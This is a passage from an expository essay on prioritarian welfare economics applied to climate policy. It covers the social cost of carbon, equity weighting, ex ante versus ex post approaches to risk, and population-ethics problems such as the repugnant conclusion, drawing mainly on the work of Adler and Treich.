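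If the payer is richer than the victim, priority for the worse off raises the SCC. For a payer on $40,000 and a later victim on $2,000, raising γ from 1 to 2 increases the weight on the victim's dollar from 63 to 200 times the weight on the payer's. Raising ρ, by contrast, always lowers the SCC. Adler and colleagues conclude that priority is not equivalent to time preference. The zero level also affects the prioritarian SCC, but in their calculations its effect is generally smaller than that of η or γ.

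In 2015, Adler and Treich concluded that priority for the worse off lowers the SCC when future generations are better off. This is consistent with the 2017 result because the 2015 paper compared prioritarianism with a utilitarianism that also has no time preference, and assumed that everyone alive at the same time is equally well off. Under those assumptions, growth makes every victim richer than the people who pay, so priority can only reduce the weight on later losses.

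In a 2022 chapter of Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice*, the economists Maddalena Ferranna and Marc Fleurbaey similarly find that prioritarianism tends to support more lenient climate policies than undiscounted utilitarianism, given the usual assumption that later generations will be better off. The result weakens if a climate catastrophe could endanger living conditions for future generations, or for the poorest people among them. So someone who already rejects time preference will often ask less of the present generation after adopting prioritarianism, while someone who starts from the standard discounted formula may have to ask more.

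### Poverty that the averages hide

Adler and colleagues name three limits of their study. RICE assumes that every region keeps growing, uses regional averages, and treats the damage from a ton of emissions as certain. The effects of the first two assumptions are easier to see, while the third requires a separate treatment of risk.

If climate change prevented a poor region from growing, its people would have a stronger claim to protection. Suppose a region stays at $2,000 a head for a century instead of growing by 2% a year to about $14,500. At η = 1, a dollar lost there at the end of the century counts about 7 times as much for a utilitarian as it would have with growth, and nearly 18 times as much for a prioritarian with γ = 1.

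It is harder to predict what inequality within a region or generation would do. Adler and Treich explore this by putting two people in each period of their savings model, with η = 0 and c-zero at $0. The first two share their consumption equally. Of the later two, the poorer gets a share π of the total. The best ratio of total future consumption to total present consumption is

c₂ / c₁ = ½ × (1 + r)^(1/γ) × [π^(1−γ) + (1−π)^(1−γ)]^(1/γ)

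If savings double (r = 1), the ratios are:

| γ | Poorer later person gets 50% | Poorer later person gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.36 |

Future inequality affects the case for saving in two opposite ways. It makes saving less attractive because 90% of the proceeds go to the richer person, but more urgent because the other person is so badly off. The first effect is stronger when γ is below 1, the second is stronger when γ is above 1, and the two cancel out when γ = 1.

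With 100 units to divide at γ = 2, inequality in the future reduces what the present generation should consume from 58.6 units to 45.9. The poorest future person still gets only about 11 units, compared with 23 for each person now. Giving the future more is an inefficient way to help that person if people's shares of future consumption can't change.

These results don't carry over directly to the 2017 calculations, which use a different zero level and usually a higher η, but they show that leaving out inequality could bias a prioritarian SCC in either direction. The model treats cutting emissions like any other form of saving, so the richer person receives 90% of the benefit. If climate damage fell mainly on the poor, cutting emissions would help them more than ordinary investment would, and the prioritarian case for cuts would be stronger.

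### Later estimates and US policy

The dollar figures from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a model Nordhaus published in 2010, and estimates of damage from newer models are higher. Few economists have addressed inequality since. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies with original SCC estimates and found that fewer than 5% of those published from 2020 to 2025 used equity weights, which give more weight to a dollar of damage when it falls on poorer people. These weights usually reflect only the fact that an extra dollar is worth less to someone richer, as in utilitarianism, and give no added priority to the worse off.

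Even without added priority for the worse off, weighting damage by income would multiply the US government's SCC by eight, according to *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, a 2024 article from the research institute Resources for the Future. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite estimates in which lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the SCC from $80 to $308, a little less than fourfold. Income weighting may therefore matter more than the discount rate, which economists have debated far more.

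US administrations have repeatedly reversed one another on the SCC. The Obama administration used it to assess major regulations. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon*, which criticizes the measure, the first Trump administration disbanded the working group behind the estimates and shifted the focus from global to domestic damage. An SCC that counts only domestic damage is even less impartial than Negishi weights, because it gives people abroad no weight.

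The Biden administration restored the SCC. According to Earth911's *The Price Tag on a Ton of Carbon*, the Environmental Protection Agency set a central estimate of $190 a ton for 2020 emissions in November 2023, using a discount rate of 2%. The estimate did not weight damage by income, although new federal guidelines allowed agencies to do so if they treated all costs and benefits the same way. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates.

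Some governments have stopped relying on the SCC for a different reason. The economist Cameron Hepburn wrote in *Climate change economics* (2017) that estimates ran from $10 to $1,000 a ton and above, depending on ethical parameters, and that some perplexed policymakers had turned to "target-consistent" pricing instead. They choose an emissions target, then set the carbon price needed to reach it. They don't have to choose values for ρ and γ, but to choose a target they still have to judge how much the present generation should give up.

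## Uncertain harms and populations that policy can change

The 2017 estimates treat the damage from a ton of CO2 as certain, but nobody knows how much the world will warm or how rich later people will be. Prioritarians therefore have to decide how to give extra weight to the worse off when a policy has several possible outcomes. Ex post prioritarians give extra weight to those who are worse off in each outcome, so they score every outcome and then average the scores by probability. Ex ante prioritarians give extra weight to those with lower expected well-being, so they average each person's well-being across the outcomes by probability before applying the function g.

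Utilitarians don't face this choice, because adding and averaging give the same answer in either order. For prioritarians the order can change the verdict, as Adler and Treich show with two people and two equally likely states of the world:

| Action | State 1: A, B | State 2: A, B | Expected: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20, 80 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 |
| b | 10, 90 | 80, 20 | 45, 55 |

Total well-being is always 100, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the two actions. If g is the square root, the ex post approach favors action a (13.74 to 13.03) and the ex ante approach favors action b (14.12 to 14.07). Any other concave g would produce the same disagreement, because a spreads well-being more equally in both states while b spreads expected well-being more equally.

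### What each approach gives up

The ex ante preference for b is odd, because a prioritarian who knew which state would occur would choose a in either case. It violates stochastic dominance, which Adler and Treich call a very compelling axiom. The ex ante approach also leads people to make plans they will later want to abandon. *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism* (Adler and Treich 2016) illustrates this with an example from the economist Roger Myerson. A father can afford eight years of college for his two children. He can give each of them four years, which will make both teachers, or toss a coin to decide which one becomes a doctor and which a clerk.

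Suppose lifetime well-being is 16 for a clerk, 37 for a teacher and 64 for a doctor. Each child expects 40 from the coin toss, so both prefer it to becoming teachers. An ex ante father with a square-root g agrees, since the toss scores 12.65 and two teachers score 12.17. But once the coin has landed, a doctor and a clerk score only 12, so he would rather make both children teachers. A government that followed the ex ante approach could likewise adopt an emissions plan and then drop it on learning who would lose.

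An ex post father chooses two teachers from the start and has no reason to change his mind, but he overrules both children, who each expect to do better from the toss. The ex post approach therefore violates the Pareto principle applied to expected well-being. Adler and Treich call it "paternalistic" in this sense, because the planner is typically more cautious about people's well-being than they are themselves.

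Adler favours the ex post approach. Voorhoeve (2013), reviewing Adler's 2012 book in *Matthew D. Adler*, says its core idea is that large-scale policies should maximize the expected value of a prioritarian SWF. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler (2024) still thinks a prioritarian can deny that Pareto has moral force when applied to expectations, but concedes that the conflict makes the utilitarian alternative plausible. The objection to the ex post approach seems weaker for climate policy than for Myerson's family, because the two children can say that they want the coin toss, whereas people born in 2150 will never be able to accept the gamble that the present generation takes for them.

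### Saving for an uncertain future

*Utilitarianism, Prioritarianism, and Intergenerational Equity* (Adler and Treich 2017), the published version of the 2016 paper, applies the two approaches to a "cake" of unknown size. One generation takes a fixed amount, and the next gets what remains.

Suppose the cake is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, with η = 0.5 and c-zero at $0. If everyone knew that it was 100 units, all three approaches would split it equally. Under uncertainty, the best splits are:

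| Approach | First generation | Second, small cake | Second, large cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 34.0 | 16.0 | 116.0 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 118.3 |

The risk increases saving under all three approaches. Under the utilitarian split, the first generation has a well-being of 11.7 and the second has an expected well-being of 14.8. An ex ante prioritarian sees the second generation as better off, so moves consumption to the first. An ex post prioritarian is more concerned that the second generation will have a well-being of only 8 if the cake is small, so saves more for it.

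The ex ante result holds for every possible risk if and only if people become less averse to a gamble over a fixed sum as they get richer. The usual well-being function has this property whenever η is above zero. An ex post prioritarian always saves more than an ex ante one if the third derivative of g is zero or positive, as it is for Atkinson's function.

Whether an ex post prioritarian also saves more than a utilitarian depends on a more complicated condition. For Atkinson's function it is

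u‴ / (−u″) ≤ 3 × (−u″ / u′) + (1 + γ) × u′ / u

where the primes mark successive derivatives of well-being with respect to consumption. Adler and Treich confirm that this holds when η is between 0 and 1 and c-zero is $0. It also holds at higher values of η and with a higher zero level. With another common choice of g, the negative exponential, the condition fails at very low levels of wealth if η is below 0.5.

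The ranking of the three approaches stays the same if people learn the size of the cake before making later decisions. But in the model, the present generation can't affect the size of the risk. Burning more fossil fuel today makes the climate risk larger, and Adler and Treich leave that case for later work.

Uncertainty also changes the social cost of carbon (SCC). Suppose a ton of emissions today will cost someone $10 in 100 years, and that person is equally likely to be consuming $72,400 or $2,000. If the payer consumes $10,000, with η = 1, γ = 1 and c-zero at $500, the SCC is about $26 for a utilitarian, $24 for an ex ante prioritarian and $54 for an ex post prioritarian. Ignoring the risk and assuming the average consumption of $37,200 gives $2.69 for a utilitarian and $1.87 for a prioritarian. In this example, ignoring uncertainty about the victim's consumption changes the SCC far more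 than the choice of social welfare function does.

### Catastrophes and the dismal theorem

An ex post prioritarian has a further choice to make. The general formula is

W = Σ πₛ × H(Σ g(uᵢ))

Here πₛ is the probability of state s, the inner sum covers everyone in that state, and H is any strictly increasing function. The simplest H leaves the inner sum unchanged. A concave H makes the planner averse to catastrophes, meaning risks that strike many people at once.

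For example, suppose two people are each at 100 and a fall would take a person to 25. One policy ensures that exactly one of them falls, while a second gives an even chance that both fall or neither does. With a square-root g, the inner sum is 15 for certain under the first policy and either 20 or 10 under the second. Both average 15, so the planner is indifferent without H, but a concave H favours the first policy.

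The economist Marc Fleurbaey uses a convex H, which ranks the shared risk higher because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. He replaces each outcome with the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. That level is 56.25 for the one-victim policy. For the shared risk it is either 100 or 25, which averages 62.5. In the cake model, a concave H makes an ex post prioritarian save even more, while Fleurbaey's H brings saving back to the utilitarian level, at least for small risks and the usual functions.

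Any H that is not a straight line violates separability once there is risk. The value of protecting a few people can then depend on how well off everyone else is or was, including people who died long ago. Utilitarians who add a similar function to their formula face the same problem, so it is not unique to prioritarianism.

Extreme risks raise a harder problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman described in his 2009 "dismal theorem." In the standard utilitarian formula, the weight on an extra dollar is c^(−η), which grows without limit as consumption, c, approaches zero. If the probability of catastrophes falls slowly enough as their severity increases, the expected weight on a future dollar is infinite, and by this formula the present generation should give up almost anything to provide it.

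A utilitarian can avoid this result by choosing a well-being function whose slope stays finite at zero consumption, or by assuming that consumption can't fall that far. Adler and Treich suggest that a prioritarian has more trouble avoiding it, because the priority weight is infinite at c-zero even when c-zero is well above $0.

Whether the expected weight is infinite depends on γ and on the approach to risk. Suppose c-zero is the lowest possible consumption and levels just above it are about equally likely. The expected weight is then infinite if γ is 1 or more and finite if it is less. An ex ante prioritarian avoids the infinite weight when c-zero is above $0, because the ex ante priority weight depends on expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian can avoid it by setting c-zero well below any consumption that might occur, but this weakens the priority for the worse off at any given γ.

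### People who might never exist

Climate policy also affects who will be born and how many people there will be. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asking whether society should promote total or average well-being. The panel expected the answer to make "a great difference" to its conclusions.

A large change in energy or transport policy will alter when people meet and conceive children, so after a few generations the population will consist of different individuals, even if its size stays the same. Adler quotes Gregory Kavka on the resulting puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. If we do nothing about a growing threat, the people who live with the consequences can't complain that we made them worse off, since under a better policy they would never have existed. As long as their lives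 are worth living, it seems we have harmed nobody.

This is awkward for Adler because the claims argument ranks outcomes by what is better or worse for particular people. If existing is neither better nor worse for someone than not existing, that person has no claim either way, and an analyst comparing the two outcomes should ignore them. But ignoring them leads to a contradiction, as Adler shows with an example:

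| Person | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | does not exist | 1 | 4 |
| Sally | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If one ignores Jane, y is better than x because Henry gains. Jane exists in both y and z, and any prioritarian ranks z higher because its total is larger and its distribution more equal. But x is better than z if one ignores Jane again. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so there is no best choice.

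Parfit would count Jane's well-being as an impersonal reason, which does not depend on anything being better for her. Adler is reluctant to do this because it gives up the idea that morality responds to people's claims. He tentatively proposes comparing Jane's life with nonexistence by asking whether a fully informed, rational and self-interested person would prefer living it to not existing at all. A life exactly as good as nonexistence has a well-being of zero, and Jane gets zero in x. With a square-root g, z then scores 7.16, y 6.61 and x 5.40, so the cycle disappears.

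Broome denies that a life can be better or worse for someone than nonexistence, and Adler admitted in 2009 that his own analysis "might well founder on closer inspection". The main objection is that Jane can't be worse off in x, because she doesn't exist in x. By 2024 Adler had accepted a reply from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug. They argue that if y is better for Jane than x, this needs to be true of her only in y, where she exists.

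### The repugnant conclusion

If the number of people can vary, the simplest extension of the formula adds up g(u) for everyone who ever lives. This is total prioritarianism, and it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population, however good the lives in it are.

Total utilitarianism has the same implication, but total prioritarianism reaches it with fewer low-level lives. For a utilitarian, it takes 100 million lives at level 1 to match one million at level 100. With a square-root g, which corresponds to γ = 0.5 in Atkinson's formula, each life at level 100 scores 10 and each life at level 1 scores 1, so 10 million are enough. At γ = 0.9, fewer than 1.6 million would be enough. A concave g protects the worst off among people who exist anyway, but when policy adds people, it also gives a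 very high value to the first few units of each new person's well-being.

In 2009 Adler considered two ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Average prioritarianism divides the score by the number of people. But it can count adding a miserable life as an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable, and its rankings can depend on how well ancient generations lived. Critical-level prioritarianism counts adding a person as an improvement only if their well-being is above some positive level. But it can rank a world in which every life is worth living below one in which no life is.

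Adler suggested that the best solution may be to accept total prioritarianism along with the repugnant conclusion. If each extra person is better off existing than not existing, each has a claim, and enough small claims could outweigh the losses of a few well-off people. He also noted but did not resolve a technical problem. When γ is 1 or more, Atkinson's function is undefined at zero, so it can't be applied to a person who doesn't exist and therefore has a well-being of zero.

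### Critical levels and extinction

By 2015, Adler and Treich favoured a different formula, which they called "a plausible master formula":

W = Σ πₛ × H(Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(u-crit)])

The inner sum covers everyone who ever exists in state s. The critical level, u-crit, is the well-being at which adding one more person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The formula uses three separate thresholds:

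- the zero level that Atkinson's function already needs;
- the level of a life just worth living, which is exactly as good as nonexistence;
- the critical level.

Adler and Treich think that order, from lowest to highest, is plausible. Moving the zero level below a life just worth living also lets the formula handle a γ of 1 or more and some lives that are not worth living.

Suppose well-being is 16 for a life just worth living and 36 at the critical level, measured from a zero level of 0. With a square-root g, a person adds the following to the inner sum:

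| Well-being | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 100 | +4 |
| 36 (critical level) | 0 |
| 25 | −1 |
| 16 (just worth living) | −2 |
| 9 (not worth living) | −3 |

No number of lives at 25 can match a million lives at 100, so the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion. But a similar trade-off arises just above the critical level, where about 48 million lives at 37 match a million at 100. The drawback Adler identified in 2009 also remains. A million people at 25 score −1 million, while 100,000 people at 9 score −300,000, so the formula ranks the smaller population as better, even though none of its members has a life worth living.

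The formula needs no special term for extinction, because the inner sum covers fewer people in states where humanity dies out early. For example, suppose that survival would add 100 billion later people at level 100, and that H leaves the inner sum unchanged. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then add 4 billion to the expected score. This gain would roughly offset the loss if 8 billion people now at 100 each fell to about 90.

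If the later people had a well-being level of 25, the same policy would lower the score by 1 billion. The formula would rank extinction above survival, even though every later life would be worth living. This is a serious drawback in a formula for climate policy, and it gets worse as the critical level rises.

To use the formula, an analyst must also choose γ, H, a zero level and a critical level, whereas a critical-level utilitarian doesn't need γ or a separate zero level. Adler and Treich add that ex ante prioritarianism is hard to combine with a changing population, because it is unclear what expected well-being to assign to someone who may never exist.

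### Adler's later view

A chapter of Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) extends the SWF framework to changing populations, and his CV at Duke Law School lists a 2022 handbook chapter called *Claims across Outcomes and Population Ethics*. The 2024 article gives a fuller argument, and its conclusion is closer to the 2009 conclusion than to the 2015 one.

Adler extends the Pareto, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton axioms to people who exist in only one of two outcomes by treating nonexistence as equal in well-being to a life just worth living. Total prioritarianism satisfies all three extended axioms, but critical-level prioritarianism violates Pareto. If a person is added whose life is slightly better than nonexistence, and nobody else is affected, Pareto ranks the outcome as better, but critical-level prioritarianism ranks it as worse when that person's well-being is below the critical level.

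The extended axioms also imply the repugnant conclusion. The argument starts with one million people at level 100, where zero again stands for a life exactly as good as nonexistence. Adding 199 million people at zero makes the outcome neither better nor worse, by Pareto. Sharing the well-being equally puts all 200 million at 0.5, which is an improvement by Pigou-Dalton. Raising them all to 1 is a further improvement by Pareto. By anonymity, any other 200 million people at level 1 would be just as good. A vast population with lives barely worth living is therefore better than the original one million people.

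Adler's proof assumes that well-being can be measured on a single numerical scale. He describes an exception, adapted from work by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in which any gain in knowledge outweighs any amount of pleasure. In that case, no number of lives that are better than a life just worth living only because they have slightly more pleasure could be better than a population of knowledgeable people. Few economists would want to build a climate model that gives knowledge this kind of priority over pleasure.

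Adler accepts that anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion intolerable has reason to reject this whole approach. But other theories have trouble avoiding it too. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite formal proofs that avoiding it requires giving something else up. In a forum discussion of Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), Dean Spears explained that many views that seem to escape the conclusion, including average utilitarianism, imply a version of it when the population includes people the choice doesn't affect, such as the dead.

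Adler's position depends most on whether existing can be better for someone than not existing. If it can, setting a critical level above a life just worth living means disregarding some people's claims. If it can't, as Adler says, one can't rank outcomes by people's gains and losses when the population varies.

### Infinite populations

If humanity never died out, the sum of everyone's well-being could be infinite, and even anonymity and Pareto would conflict. Suppose an endless series of people have well-being of 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and then the second person rises to 1. Under Pareto, this is an improvement. Yet both series contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and under full anonymity they are equally good. In 2009 Adler proposed requiring anonymity only for rearrangements of finitely many people, and using a prioritarian "overtaking"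 rule. One outcome is at least as good as another if, after some date, its running total of g(u) is never lower. This rule needs no discounting and satisfies Pareto and Pigou-Dalton, but it leaves some outcomes unranked. It also ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... above 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which the economist Geoffrey Heal considers a bias towards earlier people. Adler replies that no rule can satisfy both Pareto and full anonymity. In 2015 he and Treich added that the human population will almost certainly be finite, so an unrealistic model of endless time should not force anyone to discount well-being.
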